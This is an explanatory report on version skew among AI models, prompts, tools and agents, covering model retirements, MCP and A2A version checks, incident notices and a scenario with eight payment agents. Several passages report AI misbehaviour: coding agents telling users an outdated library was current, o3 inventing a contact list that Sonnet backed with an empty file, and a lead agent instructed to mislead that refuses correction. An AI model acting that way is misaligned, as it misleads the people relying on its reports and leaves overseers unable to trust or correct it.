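Model Context Protocol describes this lifetime as a hint, so unlike the schema leases in Google's F1 database, it binds neither clients nor servers. A client can use an expired tool list, and a server's owners can change its tools as often as they like. The owners could voluntarily imitate F1 by accepting calls in the old form for at least one full lifetime after each change and making no second change during that time.

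### Breakages in the version checks themselves

Agent software already has some bugs like the incomplete version checks that Zhang and colleagues found in older systems. The database company pgEdge documents one in its own MCP server, which originally answered every handshake with the version 2024-11-05, whatever version the client requested. OpenAI's coding agent Codex refused to connect, presumably because that revision predates the type of connection it was using. The server now answers with the newest handshake version it supports that is no newer than the client's. Codex's refusal made the fault visible, but a more tolerant client might have continued under rules it had not requested.

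According to CleverThis' *fix(a2a): update A2aVersionNegotiator to support JSON-RPC version 2.0* (2026), a developer changed the current version in its A2A version checker from 1.0 to 2.0 in April 2026 because the checker rejected "2.0". But 2.0 is the version of JSON-RPC, a general message format that A2A can use, and A2A itself had reached 1.0 only the month before. The original check may have been right, and if the checker compares this value with the A2A version in real requests, the change would make it reject correct ones.

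The labels make such confusion easy. Google Cloud's documentation describes two packages whose names end in "v1". In *Package a2a.v1*, an Agent Card has one protocol version for the whole agent, while in *Package lf.a2a.v1*, each interface has its own. A program written for one card layout will look for the version in the wrong place in the other.

These cases show that a version check can itself be wrong or out of date. They are isolated examples from projects that happened to describe them, so they do not indicate how common such bugs are.

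### What the version number leaves out

A single A2A exchange can involve three version numbers, and none of them identifies the meaning of the work. The examples come from the A2A specification:

| Number | Example | What it identifies | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-RPC version | 2.0 | The outer format of the message | Whoever parses the message |
| A2A protocol version | 1.0 | Field names, task states and rules of exchange | The receiving agent, on every request |
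| Agent's own version | 1.2.0 | The release of the agent behind the card | Nobody, before a task |

The protocol defines a skill only in ordinary language. The card gives the skill's name, description, tags and perhaps examples, and Google Cloud calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Ghumare lists this as a gap in A2A, since a developer has to use a model or a hand-written table to match a task to an agent. MCP is stricter about form because it adds a schema for each tool's inputs, but it is no stricter about meaning.

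*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 agent protocols and divides communication into three layers: whether a message arrives, whether the receiver can parse it, and whether both sides understand it the same way. It finds increasingly mature support for the first two and little for the third. In the paper's example, an agent is told to book a flight to Springfield. The protocols deliver the instruction correctly but have no built-in step for asking whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts, as a human travel agent would.

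According to Yuan and colleagues, developers handle the meaning of messages in prompts, in the code that wraps each tool and in the logic of individual applications. This is awkward for version skew because these parts change often and a protocol's version number does not cover them. Older agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL did define meaning formally, but they depended on vocabularies that experts wrote by hand and proved too rigid for wide use.

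The survey analyses the protocols' design and does not count failures. It may also slightly understate what the protocols offer, since both let the receiving side ask a question. An A2A task can pause to wait for more input, and an MCP server can return "input_required". But an agent asks only if it notices that something is unclear, as it might with an ambiguous name like "Springfield". When a meaning has changed between versions, each side has one clear reading and no reason to ask.

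Version numbers would help little in Schnurr's hospital example. Suppose System A sent patients' risk scores to System B over A2A, and A's vendor then recalibrated the scores. The message format and the protocol version would stay the same. A careful vendor would raise the agent's own version number, which the specification lets clients use to tell when a saved agent card is out of date. But B could fetch the new card, find the same skill under the same name, and keep interpreting the new scores as it did the old ones.

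## Records of AI systems whose models, prompts or tools changed

The clearest records of version problems in deployed AI applications concern retired models. Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimates that 82% of the code changes replacing a retired model came after the provider had shut it down. Evidence on changes that leave a system running but alter its behavior comes mostly from tests. Companies' incident notices are usually too short to show which versions were running together. None of the seven notices discussed below gives mismatched versions as the cause, though one from DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, comes very close.

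### Models that providers retire

Most applications built on a commercial model send requests to the provider's computers and name the model they want. Many names include a date, as in claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, so a team can keep using exactly the same model while newer ones come out, which engineers call pinning. Pinning works only until the provider retires the model, after which requests for it fail. The team can't keep running the model itself, as it could with an old software library, because it has no copy.

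Model lifetimes have shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months, according to trackers that Kim cites. OpenAI scheduled six older models for shutdown on a single day, October 23, 2026. Providers promise different amounts of warning:

| Provider | Promised notice | Replacements made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 89% |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 66% |
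| Google | An earliest possible date, published at release; at least two weeks for previews | 64% |

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) that moved away from a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to the providers' published dates. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had been shut down by the time of the study, and 72% of those were made after the shutdown. Two coders read a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine replacements. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the estimated share made after the shutdown to 82%.

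The coders' labels only partly support Kim's summary, which equates a late replacement with an application that had already started failing. The coders classed 40% of the genuine late replacements as repairs of a live failure, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying of model lists. About a third of all replacements (0.82 × 0.40) were therefore repairs of something that had stopped working. The true share could be higher, since developers don't always describe the symptom, and the sample excludes projects that broke and were never repaired.

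Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API, and only 13% of replacements came late. With about six months' notice, 59% were late for one OpenAI preview model and 97% for another. But the Assistants API is a single case, and developers using it had to rewrite their code instead of changing a model name, which may have made them plan ahead. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06.

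Calling a retired model normally produces an error, so the mismatch is visible. In 14 of 180 genuine replacements, though, the application's error handling had hidden the failure by returning an apology, an empty result or a fixed answer. One program that identified dog breeds always returned "Golden Retriever".

Changing the model name is not always enough, because a new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. A user in *Discourse AI*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, reported that a setup that worked with Claude 4.5 failed with 4.6. The software apparently prefilled the model's reply, meaning it wrote the beginning in advance, and the new model did not allow this.

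A few projects already sent their requests through an intermediate layer that can switch between models. Their repairs were fairly small, but 70% of them still came after the shutdown. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of repairs came after the shutdown, both the first time and in later retirements.

### The same instructions on a newer model

Only 4.5% of the commit messages Kim collected mention an evaluation or a regression test, so most teams probably changed models without measuring what else changed. A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on particular tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It counts a regression when the old model matched the human label exactly and the new model, given the same prompt, did not.

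Suppose the old model is right on 70 of 100 cases and the new one on 80. The new model might fix 20 cases and break 10. Going back to the old model would then break the 20 and fix the 10. In general,

cases broken by going back − cases broken by upgrading = gain in correct cases.

Rolling back after a successful upgrade therefore always breaks more answers than the upgrade did, and the tests showed this pattern. A team that has spent a month adjusting to the new model can't assume that going back to the old one is harmless.

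How much a model upgrade breaks also depends on the prompt. In the tests of two established prompts for judging relevance, EXAM led to many more regressions than UMBRELA in nearly all the model families. A prompt that worked well with the old model can therefore be a poor choice for the new one.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that an application could use, while the model answers, to predict which answers an update has made worse. It covered six benchmarks and six updates, five of them within one model family. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, the difference between the two versions' probabilities was more useful. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. An application could use a suitable signal to send doubtful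 cases back to the old model, but only until the provider retires that model.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinned versions, a test suite that runs after every model update, and a few test cases that reveal characteristic changes in behaviour. It also warns that an updated model may follow a required output format less reliably, causing the program that reads the output to fail. These points are advice rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the two studies.

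*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moved its prompts to a new model. The first migration took a couple of months, which would use up all of the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. Tursio then built a set of test tasks, ran it on each new model, and revised the prompts for failed tasks until everything passed. This cut the work to a couple of weeks.

### Tools that change under an agent

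An agent learns about its tools from their definitions, which developers often rewrite. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several of its MCP server's tools for reviewing code changes into fewer, larger ones and reduced the default set of tools. It told users that a missing tool had probably been merged into a new one or removed from the default set. Two weeks later, GitHub announced a similar merger, in which a "method" setting selects the operation. An agent whose instructions still named one of the merged tools would have looked for a tool that no longer existed.

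Some agents also received such changes late. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the client (the program running the agent) had to reconnect to a server to get new tool names and descriptions. Since its July 2026 revision, MCP has let clients check for changes without keeping a connection open.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the drop to compatibility conflicts, but their evidence is mainly error codes such as "bad request", which can have many other causes.

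They then tested 12 models on 201 tasks that used 123 of the servers. Another model played the developer and rewrote the servers' code one step at a time, for example by adding a tool, changing an input or rewording a description. Its instructions were to keep the original functions working. The 12 models attempted each task with the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five, and a further model graded the results from 1 to 10. The table shows five of them:

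| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The three strongest models did not make significantly more malformed calls or choose the wrong tool significantly more often, but errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the agent requested all trains between the two cities and received full marks. A developer model then reworded the description of one input to mention that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only one station in each city, and scored 5, although every call was valid.

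Adding tools and rewording their descriptions did the most damage, while removing tools did little. This suggests that larger sets of tools with longer descriptions may just be harder to use, which is a simpler explanation than disrupted habits. The agents read the current definitions at the start of every task and had no memory of the old ones, so they never used outdated definitions with the new tools. Extra planning, self-checking or memory raised GPT-5.4's score from 6.24 to between 6.5 and 6.7, still below the 7.23 it had with the original tools.

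A smaller test used real releases instead of simulated changes and had the opposite result. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older releases of them, so the changes that real developers made seem to have helped. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this result as confirmation that tool changes hurt agents. The experiments do support re-testing an agent whenever its tools change, even if every old call still works.

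### Safer defaults and leftover old copies

Kim and Kang demonstrated version skew in the strict sense in several cases, including GitHub's repository tool, with a model that had read one release's definition and a server that ran another. A tool in Microsoft's Azure server has the same weakness. If a call omits the setting for public internet access, release beta.31 leaves a new resource open to the public internet and beta.32 closes it.

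In two other cases, software behaved differently between releases in ways that comparing the old and new definitions would not have revealed. An older release of a widely used Git server treated part of a model's input as an option for Git and created a file, while the newer one rejected the same call. DBHub, a database server, changed data in its read-only mode in release 0.22.2 but refused to in 0.22.6.

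In all four cases the newer release is the safer one. SamMorrowDrums (2026) explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that GitHub's developers changed the default because agents and other automated programs could accidentally create public repositories and expose source code. Kim and Kang's test with a mix of old and new copies showed that the fix can backfire until every copy of the server has it. A rollback brings back the same danger. When Kim and Kang replaced every copy with the older release while calls were waiting, every waiting call requested a public repository.

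Their remedy records which release's definition the model read. If that release is no longer running, a gateway lets another one handle the call only if reviewers had approved it in advance and its effects on that particular call would be the same. They tried this on six waiting calls, three of which would have become public under the replacement:

| Rule for waiting calls | Completed safely | Made public | Stopped |
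|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original release | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve the new release as a whole | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Check each call's effects | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The method needs a reviewed description of how each server behaves. Four such descriptions covered 32 releases, three of which needed further review by a person. All of these were laboratory demonstrations and do not show how often such calls go wrong in practice.

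### Outdated knowledge in coding agents

A model's training data stop at some date, while the software it writes about keeps changing. Valentina Koniukhova, writing as yahhi, tested this in *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library* in November 2026, using 20 software libraries that had changed that year. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini) received everyday requests, such as adding the current version of a library to a small project. A hidden program graded the code from 433 runs.

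For 11 of the libraries, an agent could end up on the wrong version. When asked for the current version, agents installed it in 32 of 66 runs. They did so in all six runs for the video player Video.js and in none for Hedera or LadybugDB. The old version usually worked, and the agent told the user that it was current.

Outdated training is probably only part of the reason. For some of these libraries, the public registry still labelled the old package "latest", so an agent that checked the registry instead of relying on its training would also have been misled. Other libraries kept the old interface in the new package. The test did not compare the agents with human developers, and it included only six runs per library, two for each agent. Koniukhova, whose job is helping coding agents write better code, wrote the post with AI assistance.

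An old library does no harm if the code matches it. Skew begins when the agent writes code for the old version but the project uses the new one, or when another team's program requires the new format. The agent's assurance then makes the cause harder to find, because the user believes both sides are current.

### Search indexes and saved reasoning

Many AI applications search a company's documents before the model answers. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application computes a list for each document in advance and stores the lists in an index. When a user asks a question, the application computes a list for it and looks for the documents whose lists are closest to it.

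Two embedding models generally arrange meanings in different ways, so their lists are not comparable. Suppose the web shop has two help pages and an embedding model that uses only two numbers:

| Text | Old embedding model | New embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delivery | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each model works correctly on its own, but if the shop built its index with the old model and embeds questions with the new one, a question about refunds becomes (0, 1), which matches the delivery page perfectly. The system then answers from the wrong page without an error message. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the matches would more likely be jumbled than neatly swapped. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the database will normally reject the question, which is a syntax mismatch and much easier to notice.

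The fix follows the same order as F1's index changes. The shop builds a second index with the new model, adds every new document to both, and moves its searches over only when the second index is complete. It can switch back to the first index as long as it keeps that index up to date. Kim found that when a model was retired, projects with search indexes added a median of 155 lines of code, compared with 6 for projects that only send prompts, but did not report how many had mixed two embedding models.

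Saved reasoning raises a similar problem. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an application sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5's reasoning, but not the other way around. In data-format terms, this is backward compatible but not forward compatible. Anthropic introduced this arrangement to make it harder to copy a model by training another on its output.

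If an application moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to an older model, perhaps to save money, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning the older model can't read. The conversation continues without an error, and the developer isn't told about the dropped reasoning unless they have asked for a report. If the application has kept the full history, the reasoning is available again when it switches back to Fable 5.1.

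A second rule makes saved reasoning valid only if everything before it stays the same. If the application changes its main instructions or its list of tools during a conversation, Anthropic's system either rejects the request or discards the reasoning written before the change. A tool server that connects late is enough to trigger this. By default, the rule applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, so a developer with an older account can run every test without an error and ship a program that fails for customers with newer accounts. Anthropic warns developers about this problem and offers a setting that reveals it.

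### Seven incident notices from 2026

Most of the following notices come from dbt Labs, whose software prepares companies' data for analysis and includes an AI assistant called Wizard.

| Date | Company | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 16 | DataRobot | A template for building agents | Upgrade of a moderations library |
| April 13 | dbt Labs | AI features in the code editor | Cancelled requests left conversations in an invalid state |
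| August | dbt Labs | All agent runs | A change in an upstream service |
| August 18 | dbt Labs | The assistant's use of its tools | A new release of the assistant |
| October 2 | dbt Labs | Some requests to Anthropic's models | Upgrade of an inference endpoint |
| October 29 | dbt Labs | The assistant's data queries | It could not parse another component's replies |
| November 13 | dbt Labs | Some conversations with Anthropic's models | Identified but not named |

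DataRobot's *Agent Application Template Impacted After Moderations Library Upgrade* (2026) comes closest to an official finding of version skew. An upgrade to the moderations library broke the agent application template, which depended on it, and DataRobot fixed the problem by releasing a new version of the template. The notice does not explain why the two were incompatible.

A moderations library presumably screens what a model receives and writes, so upgrading it also affects safety. A safety test covers only the combination of model, instructions, tools and filters that the testers ran. If any of these changes, the old result is only indirect evidence about the new combination. An update that improves average results can also make particular cases worse, as happened in the studies of newer models.

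The dbt notices are harder to interpret. On August 18, dbt Labs (2026) reported that a release had caused the assistant to leave out required parameters when it used its tools. For an hour and a half, it could not read or edit files or run commands. An agent with the wrong tool definitions would behave this way, but an ordinary bug in the new release could have the same effect. In the other August notice, dbt Labs blamed an upstream service but did not name the service or say what had changed. A first repair reduced the errors but did not end them.

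The notice of October 2 concerns the computers that run the models. An inference endpoint is the address where an application sends its requests, and the provider may have many machines behind it. If an upgrade has reached only some of them, identical requests can be handled differently, much as Cloudflare's bot detector sometimes received a good file and sometimes a bad one. Pingoru's *[APAC AWS] Increased errors for Wizard CLI requests using Anthropic models* (2026) reproduces dbt's notice, which mentions increased errors rather than a complete failure. This would fit a partial upgrade, but dbt did not say whether old and new machines were running together, or whose endpoint it was.

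APIStatus.watch's *dbt Wizard SQL execution failing* (2026), a copy of the October 29 notice, describes what looks like a syntax mismatch between two dbt components. Either component may have changed, but the notice gives no reason for the mismatch. A fix came after 77 minutes.

In the November failure, some conversations with Anthropic's models returned an error on every new message, according to the notice in outages.live's *Wizard agent conversations returning errors* (2026). Users could continue the same conversation by switching to an OpenAI model. dbt Labs wrote that it had identified the cause but did not name it. outages.live also lists an almost identical incident that lasted 62 minutes, which dbt marked as resolved at about the time the November failure began.

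The stored conversation still worked elsewhere, so the fault probably lay in how Anthropic's models, or dbt's code for them, handled it. A mismatch between the stored history and newer software could have caused this. So could the bug from April, when dbt Labs traced similar errors to cancelled requests that involved no version difference. The November incident is therefore not a confirmed case of version skew.

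### Counts by cause

The notices come largely from one company because dbt publishes so many. APIStatus.watch counted 30 dbt incidents of all kinds in the 90 days to late October 2026. The five notices from August onward are a small, hand-picked part of that record. A company that published fewer notices would look more reliable even if it were not.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies bugs that developers reported in MCP software. It counts 19 issues in which an agent could not find or use an existing tool, 16 of them because of how the server had declared or registered it. It also counts 18 issues in handling tools' replies. The categories describe where a fault appeared, so a tool definition that was wrong from the start would presumably be grouped with one that became wrong when the client changed. The figures therefore don't show what share of the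 faults came from version skew.

Kim's estimate for retired models is more useful because providers publish the dates on which they retire models. Most changes to prompts, tools or serving machines have no comparable public date. To count failures caused by those changes, investigators would need incident reports that list the version of every part that was running.

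## Risk analyses: how mismatched versions among AI agents could cause serious harm

No published incident report seems to attribute serious harm to mismatched versions among AI agents. The argument that such harm could occur relies on risk analyses, a few experiments and a comparison with conventional software. Three analyses from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that work well alone but fail together, sometimes because they give the same word different meanings. None treats version differences as a separate cause of miscoordination, but version skew could produce several of the failures they describe.

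### The same word in two organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government's industry department, groups deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may share a set of rules, as sellers on a marketplace do, or agents may interact with unknown parties on the open internet. The further a deployment moves from a single owner, the less any one organisation can see or correct.

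The part of the framework closest to version skew is what Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence, in which two organisations' agents attach different meanings to the same field name, status flag or unit. One of their examples is a field labelled "authorised".

Reid and colleagues describe semantic divergence between organisations that have no common vocabulary. Version skew can cause the same problem between organisations that once shared a vocabulary, if one of them later changes its model, prompt or software. Reid and colleagues propose that participants agree on the meaning of key terms and test their agents together, but an agreement or a test covers only the versions in use at the time. If ten organisations each change their agents once a month, the combined system changes about 120 times a year, or every three days. They also recommend updating tests as the surrounding agents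 change, but a joint test every three days would be expensive. The organisations could instead retest only when a change affects an agreed term, but whoever makes the change would have to notice that it does.

One of the framework's hypothetical examples is nearly a case of version skew. A buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. The buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent read its limit only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The agent acted on an old version of its permissions, and because the deal involves another company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

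### Agents that are competent alone

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the term miscoordination for agents that share a goal but fail to achieve it together. It reports a test in which two language models acted as drivers who had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One model had been trained on the US rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

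Each driver would presumably have done well among drivers trained like itself, just as each program in the web shop passed its own test. The experiment is small, uses older models, and does not separate harm caused by the clash of conventions from harm caused by the special training alone.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources. This is plausible for agents that know they may differ. After an unannounced update, neither agent has a reason to ask about differences, so better communication would probably help less.

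The third analysis, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), is based on recordings of more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and held private information. The 488 scenarios included legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. The paper lists 20 types of failure derived from the recordings, none of which concerns versions. Two resemble version skew. In one, an agent acts on an approval that has lapsed, and in the other, two parties file records that disagree where they should match.

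Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid a calculation. Such claims were checked only where the system forced it, for example through a program that compared two results and reported a failure. Automated tools did much of the classification, and the study is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur.

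There is one rough figure for how often agents fall back on old information. Cemri and colleagues classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of agent teams. *Token Coherence* (2026) summarises their results and reports that 2.8% involved an agent that lost part of its conversation history and returned to an earlier state of the work. The cause was lost text rather than an upgrade, but the agent was out of step with its team in a similar way.

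### How a mistake spreads

A mistake by one agent becomes more serious when others build on it. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

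The episode involved no version mismatch, but it shows how a misread message could persist in shared files after the agent that misread it had been corrected. An agent's honest mistake about its own abilities can also spread. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, the only agent with web access concluded that it had none after one of its tools rejected two requests. It never tried another tool that would have worked, and the team failed the task.

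Correct final answers can hide a breakdown between agents. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) tuned teams of agents for one subject and tested them on others. A team tuned for legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, compared with 38.9% for a team tuned for science. But on science questions, the legal team's score for keeping to assigned roles was only 22% of its score on legal questions. In one example, an agent assigned to validate another agent's work ignored it and solved the problem again.

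The individual models could get some answers right without working together. Agents on different versions could therefore pass a test that checks only final answers, even while misreading each other. The misreading would matter once an agent needed a fact it could not work out alone, such as whether a person had approved a payment.

### An illustrative scenario with eight payment agents

Suppose a company has eight agents that make payments, each handling 100 requests an hour. A separate agent, the sender, checks the requests automatically and passes them on. One request in ten is large enough to need a person's approval.

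Under the old convention, the sender asks a person about each large request and marks it "approved" once the person agrees. An update changes "approved" to mean "passed the automatic check", and the payment agents now have to ask a person themselves. The update reaches the sender and seven payment agents. The eighth still reads "approved" as a person's approval and pays large requests immediately. Assuming every request passes the automatic check, the number of unapproved payments an hour is

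k × 100 × 0.10 = 10k,

where k is the number of payment agents still using the old meaning while the sender uses the new one.

| Sender | Payment agents | Unapproved payments an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Old meaning | All eight old | 0 |
| New meaning | All eight new | 0 |
| New meaning | Seven new, one old | 10 |
| New meaning | All eight old, after a rollback of seven | 80 |
| Old meaning | Seven new, one old | 0, but people review 70 payments twice |

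The update goes live at 9 a.m. By 1 p.m., the eighth agent has made 40 unapproved payments. It appears to be working best of the eight because it finishes large requests at once while the others wait for human approval. Staff conclude that the update has slowed the other seven and roll them back, much as Knight's technicians did. If they find the real cause at 2 p.m., another 80 unapproved payments will have gone out in that hour, for a total of 120. Without the rollback, the total would have been 50.

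Stopping the eighth agent would end the harm but reduce the company's capacity by an eighth. If the company wants to undo the whole update, it should first return the sender to the old meaning, because that step would only make people review some payments twice. Staff would also have to hold any unpaid requests that the sender had marked under the new meaning.

The harm depends on which payments people would have refused. If they refuse one large request in 20, about six of the 120 payments should not have gone out. The other 114 went to the right recipients for the right amounts, so few people would complain, and the fault could last much longer than five hours.

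### Where language models differ from ordinary programs

The payment agents might behave differently from Knight's router because they are language models. An outdated agent could notice that approvals now arrive within a second, or in the middle of the night, and ask whether a person had given them. A conventional program would do this only if a developer had anticipated the problem.

Agents ask questions when something is visibly missing. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent preparing a legal paper found only four of its eight source documents and asked a colleague for the rest. In a negotiation, a buyer's agent read out the terms it was about to file so that both copies would match. These habits could catch version skew if the agents also stated what their terms meant.

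However, agents that notice a problem do not always act on it. In one security scenario, an analyst agent found that the lead agent had isolated the wrong computer. The analyst objected and gave evidence, but the lead, which had private instructions to mislead, refused to change anything. The analyst's written account named the right computer, but the isolated-machine field in its record still listed the wrong one.

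Language models can also guess at missing information, where a strict program would stop. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, without the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the agents had used a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists as a known weakness that agents may substitute something for a missing item instead of admitting uncertainty.

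This kind of guessing can turn a syntax mismatch into a semantic one. Suppose the payment update also replaced a field called "approver" with one called "check_id". A strict program on the old version would reject the message, and staff would see errors within minutes. A language model might treat the check number as evidence of approval and make the payment. These studies did not test how often models would do this after an update, so the rate is unknown.

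Developers can put a strict program in front of the model to reject malformed messages, which makes a syntax mismatch visible again. The program won't catch a well-formed message in which the meaning of "approved" has changed.

Agents' behavior is also less repeatable. Most of the upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied occurred every time, but a group of agents can start from the same state and reach different results. If a mismatch misled an agent in 2% of exchanges, a team would need about 149 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 800 requests an hour in production, it would happen about 16 times an hour. A fresh installation is also a weaker test of whether version skew caused a failure. Agents on matching versions sometimes fail too, so the team would have to compare failure rates with and without the mismatch.

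One clear advantage of language models is that they can follow an explanation included in a message. The sender could write "approved by the automatic check only; no person has reviewed this", and an outdated agent might act on that even though nobody had updated it. An outdated program would ignore the extra words. This only works if the sender's developers know that the message's meaning has changed. Bitcoin's developers, for example, did not know in 2013 that they had removed a rule.

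### F1's conditions applied to agents

Rae and colleagues' proof for Google's F1 database depends on conditions that groups of agents meet only in part:

| F1's condition | Agents with one owner | Agents with several owners |
|---|---|---|
| A declared schema contains every difference | Possible for message formats, not for the effects of a new prompt or model | Harder, since each owner sees only its own changes |
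| The operations are known and each works correctly | No, because the model chooses its actions and can make mistakes | No |
| At most two neighbouring versions are live | Possible, if the owner enforces leases | Only if all the owners agree to a common limit |
| All data are in the shared store | No, because conversations and memories hold copies | No, and other companies keep their own records |
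| The application can cope with the new schema | Often, because a model can adapt to a renamed field, but it may guess | The same |

The limit on live versions carries over best to AI agents. In many agent frameworks, a coordinating program puts the full new version of a shared document into the next prompt of every agent that may need it. *Token Coherence* proposes a cap on how many reasoning steps an agent may take with an outdated copy. The cap is like F1's lease but counts steps instead of minutes. It would cover shared documents, but an agent's instructions and permissions can also go out of date. A lease on the purchasing agent's $20,000 limit would have made the agent reread the limit before closing the deal.

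Even so, something has to enforce the cap, as F1's data store does for leases. The payment company could have its payment system refuse any payment released by an agent whose instructions have expired.

The first two conditions can hold only for a small, conventional part of the system. For example, a program could release a large payment only if it finds a record that a named person signed, regardless of what the agent says about approval. Developers could describe that program's few operations completely and change them in steps, as F1's engineers did. The agents on either side could still misunderstand each other, but a misunderstanding could not make the program release a large payment without that record.

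### Is this ordinary reliability work?

One can object that none of this needs a separate theory of AI risk, because many failures in groups of agents are ordinary bugs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one in which an agent handed a task to another, but the software added the user's message to the shared history too late, so the second agent found no task. The fix is to do two steps in the right order. Confirming every machine's version, upgrading readers before writers and retiring old names would likewise prevent the payment failure.

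This objection seems largely right for agents within one company. It is weaker when the agents belong to several companies, because nobody can order a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and the bank between them to upgrade or roll back together.

Agents may also carry out the repairs. The engineer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents respond first when a system fails and call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but worries that agents could try a repair, make matters worse and keep trying. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did.

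No such incident yet supports this prediction, but the payment scenario shows how one could happen. An agent comparing processing times would have the same misleading evidence as the staff and could roll back seven agents within seconds.

### What output limits miss

The cause of a fault still matters when a company has good limits, though Knight's case might suggest otherwise. A cap on volume would miss the payment fault, just as it would miss the web shop's discount race. If people refuse one large request in 20, the company normally makes 720 small and 76 large payments an hour, and the mistaken rollback raises the total only from 796 to 800.

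A more specific rule would detect the fault in its first hour:

large payments made ≤ approvals that people signed.

One outdated agent breaks this rule by ten payments an hour. Like the rule that would have caught Knight's surplus orders, this rule works without information about versions. But the company has to choose it in advance, and it needs a record of approvals that the agents cannot write to.

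Delays also help, because a payment to another company can be hard to recover. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. If a fault causes ten unapproved payments an hour, staff need T hours to stop it, and payments become final after h hours, then 10 × (T − h) payments become final before staff stop the fault, or none if h is at least T. For a five-hour fault, a two-hour wait reduces the number from 50 to 30, and a one-day wait reduces it to zero. The wait also delays every legitimate payment by the same amount.

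### One version everywhere or several?

Running identical agents everywhere and stopping them all for each upgrade would not fully remove version skew, because the agents' stored memories would still come from the old version. A flaw in the shared version would also affect every agent at once.

Suppose each version has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If eight agents run the same version, there is a 1% chance that all eight fail together. If they run eight versions whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 7.7%, but the chance that all eight fail is practically zero. The expected number of failing agents is 0.08 in both cases. Running different versions therefore makes total failure much rarer but partial failure more common. It also creates 28 pairs of agents with mismatched versions that may misunderstand each other, compared with none when all eight run the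 same version.

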